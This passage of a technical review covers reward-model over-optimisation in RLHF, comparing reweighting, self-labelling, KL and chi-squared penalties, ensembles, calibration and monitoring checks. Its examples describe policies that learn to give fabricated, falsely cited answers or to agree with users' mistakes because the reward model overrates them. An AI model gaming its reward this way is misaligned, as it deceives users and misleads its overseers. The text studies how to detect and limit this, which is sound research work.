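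The weights become a problem when the two policies barely overlap. In the three-answer example, a comparison between the correct and fabricated answers has a weight of 44 after training with β = 4. A dataset of 100 comparisons from the starting policy would contain about one such pair, and the new reward model would depend heavily on that one rater's choice. The dataset also has a 37% chance of containing no such pair, in which case weighting cannot make up for the missing comparison.

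Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, and its sampling term shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so offsetting a weight of 44 in that term would take more than 1,900 times as many comparisons. The problem is worse for long responses because their weights multiply across words.

To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their main language-model experiments. A pair that the current policy is a million times more likely to produce then gets a weight of 1.014, so the refitted reward model trains on nearly the original dataset.

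A summarisation policy with 1 billion parameters trained with this method beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training. A large reward model served as the gold judge. Each time the method refits the reward model, it also starts measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, so these results don't isolate the effect of refitting. A single-run comparison separated the effects of some of these changes.

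| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.6% |
| First reward model kept, KL penalty measured from a later policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from moving the KL penalty's reference point. Results also showed no clear trend as the exponent rose from 0.001 to 0.03, which suggests the exact weights mattered little.

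The weights had a clearer role in a toy problem with two-number outputs, where Ackermann and colleagues didn't flatten them. The reward model had only four hidden units, too few to fit the whole bumpy reward surface. Reweighting made it accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while a policy trained against the fixed reward model stalled. A larger reward model with plenty of data could fit the whole region the data cover, so reweighting would help it less.

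### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word it reads or writes. Huang, Xia and colleagues found in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) that responses with similar hidden states tend to get similar scores and similar preference labels. Their method, R2M, therefore gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the text.

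An attention layer selects relevant information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own summary of the response. The weight on the new information increases during training. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. It then trains only the attention layer and the final scoring layer on these pairs, which adds little computation.

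With LLaMA3-8B as the policy, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an automatic judge, from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating the scoring layer without the hidden states raised it to only 31.0%. On summaries, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%, but updating only the scoring layer lowered it to 66.9%. The hidden states therefore seem to have contributed something beyond the extra training. When Huang and colleagues used the hidden states but left the new parts untrained, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 28.4% to 24.4%, about the same as when they replaced the hidden states with random noise.

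R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons from 72.3% to between 77.4% and 78.6%. Huang and colleagues cite higher reward scores and larger policy changes as further signs of success, but the win rates are better evidence because over-optimisation would also produce both.

The labels are the weak part of R2M, because if the reward model gives a bad response the highest score in its group, R2M trains the model to prefer that response even more strongly. An additional loss term widens the gaps between scores. Huang and colleagues argue that random noise in the scores averages out, but an error that favours the same kind of response every time would not.

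### Can self-labelling correct a confident error?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, identified a problem with comparing only the highest and lowest scores. Two correct answers to a question about a passage's topic, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", scored 7.469 and 7.719, so this rule would teach the reward model to prefer one wording to the other.

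Their method, SAVE, adds a second output to the reward model that predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to each prompt. It then trains the reward model to raise scores above this average and lower scores below it. In the example, the predicted average was 5.375, so both answers count as good. Early in training, SAVE ignores scores close to the average, and it becomes less selective later.

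Averaged over six benchmarks, the reward model's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and to 77.3% with a stronger one. More training on existing comparisons gave 76.4%, and pairing the highest and lowest scores gave 76.0% to 76.1%. After adjusting for length, a new policy trained against the best reward model won 54.2% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, compared with 51.7% for one trained against the original. Training took 29 hours instead of 26.

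The three-answer example suggests that SAVE can't correct a confident error, and these gains don't show that it can. The reward model scores the correct, vague and fabricated answers 1, 0.5 and 2. The starting policy's average score is 0.765, so SAVE would push up the scores of the correct and fabricated answers. After the policy is trained with β = 4, its average is 1.461, so SAVE would push the correct answer's score down and the fabricated one's up. Filtering out scores near the average wouldn't help at the start, because the fabricated answer's score is the furthest from it.

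Wang and colleagues prove that policy training exposes the reward model's weaknesses, but the proof assumes that SAVE's loss rises as the reward model's errors grow. The loss is computed only from the reward model's own scores, so it is low when the reward model confidently overrates a response. The assumption therefore fails in the case that matters most for over-optimisation.

Self-labelling can still reduce inconsistent errors. If the reward model scores a good answer highly in most wordings but too low in a few, training on its own labels may make those scores more consistent. The experiments measured accuracy on fixed benchmarks and wins under automatic judges, so they don't show how the true reward changes when a policy trains against SAVE for a long time.

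Wang and colleagues also tested R2M. It improved all three measures for the stronger policy. For the weaker one, it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 16.3% to 17.5% but lowered the unadjusted rate from 24.4% to 21.1%.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Restraining the policy avoids the need to label its outputs, but the restraint has to limit the outputs that the reward model overrates. Kwa and colleagues' theorem on heavy-tailed errors shows how a KL penalty can fail to do this.

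Suppose a policy produces outputs scoring above some threshold t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the starting policy. Its average score rises by at least about 10, however large t is. Whether the KL penalty prevents this depends on how quickly outputs scoring above t become rare under the starting policy as t grows.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL if the starting share is 1/t² | KL if the starting share is e⁻ᵗ |
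|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy 1/t² tail, the policy can gain 10 points for almost no KL by using a rarer and more badly overrated output. The true reward barely changes, because nearly all the outputs are the same as before. With the exponential tail, the KL required stays close to 10, so any KL limit below that prevents the policy from gaining 10 points in this way.

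Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would score very highly under a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Using the best result 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by 13.35 and the average score by less than 0.03, so they found no sign of the problem in this reward model. Their theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and ordinary training might not produce them.

Bounding the reward model's scores prevents this kind of failure but not ordinary over-optimisation. In the three-answer example, no score exceeds 2, but training still replaces correct answers with fabricated ones. Kwa and colleagues prove a guarantee for light-tailed errors, but only if the errors are independent of the true reward, which they think is unlikely in practice.

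### The chi-squared penalty on state visits

Laidlaw and colleagues derived a different penalty from their lower bound on the true reward. The policy maximises

E[ r ] − λ · √χ², where λ = σ · √(1 − ρ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores under the starting policy, and ρ is their correlation with the true reward. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how many times more common an output has become, whereas the chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself and so is much larger when a very rare output becomes common.

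The starting policy in the three-answer example has σ = 0.28 and ρ = 0.73, which gives λ = 0.19. The best policy under the chi-squared penalty then gives the correct answer 92.1% of the time, the fabricated answer 7.9% and the vague answer never. Its true reward is 0.92, compared with at most 0.79 under the KL penalty. The chi-squared penalty is light for abandoning a common answer and heavy for promoting a rare one, which helps in this example. It would help less if the reward model overrated something that the starting policy already did often. Calculating ρ also requires some true rewards for the starting policy's outputs.

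For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often the policy reaches each state, or each combination of state and action. Penalising unusual actions isn't always enough. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step looked normal but eventually led to dangerous glucose levels. These frequencies can't be calculated directly, so a second network learns to tell the current policy's states from the starting policy's, and its output is used to estimate the ratio between the two policies' frequencies.

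The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Each penalty column gives the result for the better of the KL and chi-squared penalties, each at its best-performing strength.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on state visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
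| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same | not tested |

State penalties did best on all four tasks with many steps, most clearly for glucose. A chatbot that gives a single response has no later states to reach, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. For the chatbot, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. Choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward, so a designer without any labels might get worse results than those in this table.

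### Keeping the policy within the reward model's data

KL and chi-squared both measure distance from the starting policy, which isn't always the same as distance from the reward model's training data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure distance from the training data more directly. They train the reward model both to score the responses in its dataset and to predict each next word in them. If the policy produces a word that is impossible in context according to these predictions, the response is outside the region the data support.

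Training then gives everything that follows an unsupported word the lowest possible value. Supported words keep their usual value, so the policy can move far from its starting point if the data cover the new region. In theory, an unsupported word has a probability of exactly zero, but language models never predict that, so a practical version needs a cutoff.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a reward model is more accurate on supported responses by pairing responses from RLHF training with responses from the initial policy. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. With three sizes of reward model, the gold score kept rising under their method, while most alternatives over-optimised. Their method also avoided over-optimisation at KL distances where ordinary KL penalties failed to prevent it.

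However, a response can be wrong without containing any unusual words. In the three-answer example, the fabricated answer makes up 1% of the data, so every word of it has support and the method would not change its score of 2. According to the paper's proof, the method converges to the supported policy that scores highest under the reward model, which may not be the best under the true reward. Dai and colleagues also warn that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported responses.

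### Ensembles and scores that are easy to reverse

Another approach is to look for signs of uncertainty in the reward model, such as disagreement among several reward models (an ensemble). The policy then trains on their lowest score, or on their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. If one of four reward models scores the fabricated answer 0 and the others score it 2, taking the lowest score removes the incentive to give that answer.

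An ensemble fails when all its reward models make the same mistake, such as rewarding citations, which is likely if they trained on the same data. Dai and colleagues tried both kinds of ensemble with four reward models and attributed the remaining over-optimisation to shared errors on unfamiliar responses. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate reliability from a single reward model. Many training methods sample a group of responses to each prompt and make those with above-average scores more likely. The most damaging mistake is therefore to put a bad response above the average. Ono and colleagues calculate how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move a response to the other side of the average:

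Δ = |score − average score| / ‖h − average h‖

where h is the list of features that the final layer uses to score the response. The method multiplies the response's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is. Suppose that two responses both score 0.5 above average, but their features are 1 and 5 units from the average features. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.08, the multipliers are 0.84 and 0.2, so the response with unusual features has much less influence. A response with Δ below ε gets a negative multiplier, which reverses the direction of its update.

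On summarisation and chatbot tasks, Ono and colleagues report higher win rates than an ensemble, behaviour-supported optimisation and standard training in most settings. The method needs no extra reward models or access to the original training data. But it tests only small changes to the final layer. If the earlier layers represent an invented source in the same way as a real one, an answer citing the invented source could have a high score and ordinary features, and the method would treat the score as reliable.

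### Does stricter training beforehand make things worse?

A designer can also restrain the policy before training it against the reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this made later over-optimisation worse. They first trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. They used penalty strengths of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. (They call this setting β, but a higher value means a stricter penalty, unlike β elsewhere in this text.) They then trained each policy against the average score of three reward models, with accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems as the true reward.

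They measured over-optimisation by dividing the reward-model score and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracting the accuracy ratio from the score ratio. The positive gaps over training added up to 31.1 for the least strict policy, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strictest.

The evidence is weak. Three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. The penalty strength from the first stage also set the KL penalty in the second, so either stage could have caused the difference.

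The measure is unstable too. In the least strict run, the gap fell as low as −3 million, probably because the formula divides by the starting accuracy and that was zero or very close to it. The total ignores negative gaps, so it leaves out those steps.

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that strict training makes a policy's responses less varied and so easier to push into the reward models' errors. But the three policies' responses were almost equally varied before the second stage, with entropies of about 0.81 to 0.82. The paper's proof also shows that a stricter penalty keeps entropy the same or increases it, which is the opposite of the paper's stated claim. The strictest policy's responses were closer to the reward models' training data, although the reward models disagreed about them more.

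A policy whose outputs vary little may still be a poor starting point for later training, because it offers few alternatives to choose from. These results don't establish that, and they give a designer little reason to loosen a KL penalty.

### Comparisons with fresh labels

Most of these experiments compare one label-free method with another. Ackermann and colleagues mention collecting new comparisons as the obvious alternative to reweighting, but set it aside as too slow and expensive. Their gold model could have labelled the current policy's summaries cheaply, which would have shown how much of the benefit of new comparisons they could get from reweighting.

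Laidlaw and colleagues' results come closer, because a policy trained on the true reward effectively gets a fresh label for everything it does. The best penalties achieved 84% of that policy's improvement over the starting policy in the traffic task and 86% in the glucose task. In the gridworld they did slightly better than training on the true reward, which evidently hadn't found the best policy. In the pandemic task they achieved only 21%, because the proxy left out the political cost of lockdown decisions and constraining the policy can't supply that missing information.

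In Dandapanthula and colleagues' trivia experiment, the judge rewarded agreement with the user's mistakes, so a stricter KL penalty could at best have kept the error rate near its starting value. Labelling every answer reduced the error rate almost to zero. Similarly, correcting the fabricated answer's score in the three-answer example takes only a few labels and allows a true reward of 0.99, compared with 0.92 under the chi-squared penalty.

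The designer can combine new labels with methods that restrain the policy. Wolf and colleagues collected new labels in every round and still got better results from an ensemble when they used their larger reward models. A penalty can also keep the policy close to the labelled outputs until the next batch of labels arrives, so the designer has to buy fewer batches.

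## Measuring a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own outputs

The reward model may be wrong about the policy's current outputs even if a designer buys new labels or restrains the policy. The designer can't detect these errors from the reward model's scores, because the scores also rise during over-optimisation. A good result on a public benchmark is also weaker evidence of the model's accuracy on these outputs than it seems.

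### When a benchmark and the policy disagree

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses, with labels showing which response is better. Accuracy is the share of comparisons that the reward model gets right, so it depends on which responses the benchmark contains.

Suppose a benchmark consists of pairs of different answers from the starting policy in the three-answer example. Reward model A, from the same example, overrates the fabricated answer. Reward model B never overrates the fabricated answer, but it ranks the vague answer above the correct one on a fifth of similar questions. The policy trained against A with β = 4 produces a very different mix of pairs from the benchmark's.

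| Pair of answers | Share of benchmark | Share of trained policy's pairs | A's accuracy | B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and vague | 96.1% | 9.7% | 100% | 80% |
| Correct and fabricated | 2.0% | 79.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Vague and fabricated | 1.9% | 10.6% | 0% | 100% |

On the benchmark, A scores 96% and B scores 81%. On the trained policy's answers, A scores 10% and B scores 98%.

If the labels are marks on the same scale as the reward model's scores, the designer can also compare the average score with the average mark. For A, the gap between these averages grows from 0.02 to 0.98. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no fixed zero point, so the designer should put both rewards on a common scale and then watch how the gap changes.

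Researchers have found similar disagreements in practice. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive link between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench went with worse policies.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, separately with two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, one policy's scores kept improving while the other's collapsed.

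The judges write out their reasons, so Lai and colleagues measured how often a correct choice came with a reason that didn't match a reference explanation. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In a typical case, a user is upset and the judge chooses the sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. The choice is correct on the benchmark, but a policy can exploit the judge's preference by adding bullet points to any reply. Two judges are too few to establish the cause, and Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference explanations and also decided whether the judges' reasons matched them.

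*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that judges improved on held-out answers from the same source as their training data, whether that source was the policy or other models. However, the judges trained on other models' answers did not improve performance on the downstream task.

### Accurate rankings with nearly equal scores

A reward model that ranks the policy's outputs perfectly may still improve the policy very little. Suppose it scores the correct, vague and fabricated answers 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50. The differences between its scores are a fiftieth of the true differences, which has the same effect as dividing β by 50. Training on these scores with β = 8 would raise the true reward from 0.745 to only 0.756, whereas training on the true reward would raise it to 0.99.

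Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance, which is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's outputs for one prompt. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

size of the policy gradient ≤ SD(r) × RMS size of the gradient of log π

where SD(r) is the square root of the reward variance. If the scores are nearly equal, the gradient is small and the policy barely moves. The gradient could in principle grow quickly once training starts, but Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times (reward variance)^(−1/3), so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer.

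Multiplying every score by 50 would fix the problem in the three-answer example. The problem is harder to notice and correct when a reward model's scores vary widely across a benchmark but are nearly equal for one policy's responses.

Razin and colleagues tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a large reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. Some prompts came with pairs of responses from the starting policy, and the rest with responses by other models from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance.

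| Prompts with starting-policy pairs | Reward variance | Accuracy on starting policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would rank the last reward model highest, although it is the least accurate on the policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy were poor for training policies and tended to cause over-optimisation. Replacing a quarter of the on-policy data with UltraFeedback barely reduced accuracy on the policy's outputs and raised it by ten points elsewhere, so a mixture looks like the safer choice.

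They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of only 0.111 by squeezing the true reward's scores together. It raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model worked better than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned reward models and could fall.

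After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, largely because the comparison included the squeezed reward model. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because the model was inaccurate.

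### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose two reward models each give a high score to a different good response to a prompt, and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes writes the first response but almost never the second can learn from the first reward model. It learns almost nothing from the second, which gives nearly all its responses the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that the better reward model for one policy can be the worse one for another, and in their experiments the best of four public reward models changed from one policy to another.

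Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that the model used to build a reward model has a large effect. On most prompts in their benchmark, a reward model must pick the best of four responses. With the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, they also used reward models to choose the best of 16 responses and to train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The last two columns give average scores on different sets of ordinary language-model tests, so they aren't comparable with each other.

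| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu 3 8B models | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built from Tulu 3 8B, fitted on different prompts from those used in PPO | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models did best on the benchmark and at choosing among 16 responses, but PPO training against them did little to raise the policy's score from its initial 54.1. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were built from the same pretrained model, so the mismatch between them arose in later training. Malik and colleagues tried a second KL penalty, and the gap remained.

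One likely reason is that choosing among 16 responses stays close to the starting policy, while PPO moves away from it. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. A very low benchmark score did predict failure in PPO, but the nine Tulu-based reward models in the first row gave about equally good PPO results despite a 19-point range in benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe using their own policy's model family, instead of downloading the reward model itself. The comparison included only three Llama-based reward models and one starting policy, so the size of the penalty could be quite different in other setups.

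### Some errors matter more than others

One improvement is to adjust benchmark accuracy for the policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ignore a wrong ranking if all the worse responses score below the policy's average, because training generally won't make those responses more common.

They also prove that some errors in a reward model help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1, and the policy writes the mediocre response much more often than the best one. Training on the true reward first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre response, and the policy can stay there for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay.

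Another of their results is that errors on responses whose starting probability is below a threshold hardly affect training, but this threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Rare overrated outputs can therefore still matter when training is long. In the three-answer example, similarly, the fabricated answer is nearly harmless at β = 1 and dominant at β = 8.

Shang and colleagues tested their adjusted accuracy with 13 reward models and four language models. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. A single accuracy measurement before training evidently doesn't capture most of what determines the result.

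### A reward that stayed accurate without new labels

A reward model doesn't always need fresh labels to stay accurate. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used a judge with about 26 billion parameters that reads a mathematics solution and returns the probability p that the final answer is correct. They adjusted this probability with two numbers, a and b:

reward = σ( a · log(p/(1 − p)) + b )

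They fitted a = 1.036 and b = −0.556 to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, so a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71. They then kept the judge, a and b fixed while training Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps.

All 25,600 answers the policy gave during training were labelled using an answer key, but the labels didn't affect the reward. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

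An average gap can hide errors that cancel out, so Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured expected calibration error, which sorts answers into ten groups by predicted probability and averages the absolute difference between prediction and accuracy across the groups. The calibrated judge's error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge based on the same language model. A judge that gave every answer the overall success rate would have a calibration error of zero, but the policy couldn't learn from its identical scores. The mean squared error of the probabilities penalises such a judge, and it was also lower for the calibrated judge, at 0.077 compared with 0.106.

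The evidence covers one training run of a small policy, a judge about 15 times its size, and problems with definite answers. A hundred steps may be too few for over-optimisation to appear. The ordinary judge's gap also stayed within a narrow range, from −0.09 to −0.13, so the better calibration may not explain the stability. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge.

The calibration failed when the problems changed. In a separate run on problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems but haven't tested this. On programming problems, though, recalibrating with 100 new labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. A designer who changes the prompts should repeat the calibration check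 even if the policy has hardly changed.

### Perturbations as a test

Perturbations can also test a reward model before training. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes pairs of responses from a benchmark and applies ten kinds of edit. Five change the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five change the responses, for example by substituting synonyms, adding length or translating them into another language.

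For each pair, they calculate the reward model's confidence in the better response, σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), before and after the edit. The effect size is the average loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses across pairs. To test whether the loss could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual losses many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. They also correct for running ten tests.

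On chat prompts, 22 of 26 reward models showed a significant loss of confidence when the responses were translated, and 20 of those 22 also did when synonyms replaced some of the words. The other four showed no significant loss under any edit. Losses were much rarer on mathematics and code.

Zang and colleagues then trained policies against ten of the reward models, once with ordinary data and once with perturbed prompts and responses. The larger a reward model's loss, the more the perturbed training tended to harm its policy (rank correlation −0.881). However, they compared each perturbed policy only with its counterpart trained on ordinary data, so a reward model that produced poor policies in both cases could still look robust.

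A reward model passes the test if a set of familiar edits doesn't weaken its preferences on benchmark pairs, whether or not those preferences are right. A reward model that gave every response the same score would pass, with a confidence of 0.5 before and after each edit. The test also doesn't cover responses unlike those in the benchmark, so reward model A could pass it on pairs of correct and vague answers and still overrate the invented source. Applying the edits to the current policy's responses would make the test more relevant, but checking whether the original scores were right would still require labels.

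### A check to run during training

Developers often monitor training with the reward model itself. For *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open language model, they recorded the reward model's score on a separate set of prompts every five steps. This can reveal overfitting to the training prompts but not over-optimisation. A useful check needs some true rewards:

1. Set aside some prompts from training. At regular intervals, starting before the first step, sample several responses to each from the current policy and score them all with the reward model.
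2. Label one random response and the top-scored response to each prompt.
3. For each of the two samples, subtract the average true reward from the average reward-model score.
4. Compare both gaps with their values at earlier checks.

The random sample estimates how good the policy is. The top-scored sample gives earlier warning, because training is about to make those responses more common. If the starting policy gave 16 answers to each of 100 questions like the one in the three-answer example, the top-scored sample would contain about 15 fabricated answers, compared with one in the random sample. The average overestimate would be about 0.30 in the top-scored sample and 0.02 in the random sample. Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a reward model can guide training almost perfectly if it ranks the top 10% or so of responses correctly, even if it misjudges the rest.

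The two samples should stay separate, since the top-scored responses aren't typical of the policy. Almost any imperfect reward model will overrate the responses it scores highest, so a widening gap between their scores and labels is more informative than a positive one. If the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, a gap measured on 100 labels has a standard error of 0.03, and a change between two independent checks has to exceed about 0.08 to be distinguishable from chance. Both samples can still miss rare errors.

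If the true reward on the random sample has clearly fallen, the designer should stop and return to an earlier version of the policy. If it is still rising but either gap has widened, the designer should refit the reward model. The designer can add the labels from the check to the new training data, but the next check then needs fresh labels, because a reward model looks more accurate on examples it was fitted to.

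A gap can also widen harmlessly if the reward model's scores rise equally for every response to a prompt. The paired labels help to distinguish this case because they show whether the top-scored response is better than the random one. In the three-answer example at β = 4, the top-scored of 16 answers is almost certain to be the fabricated one, while a random answer is correct 45% of the time. Choosing the top-scored answer is then worse than choosing at random, and further training against this reward model would make the policy worse.
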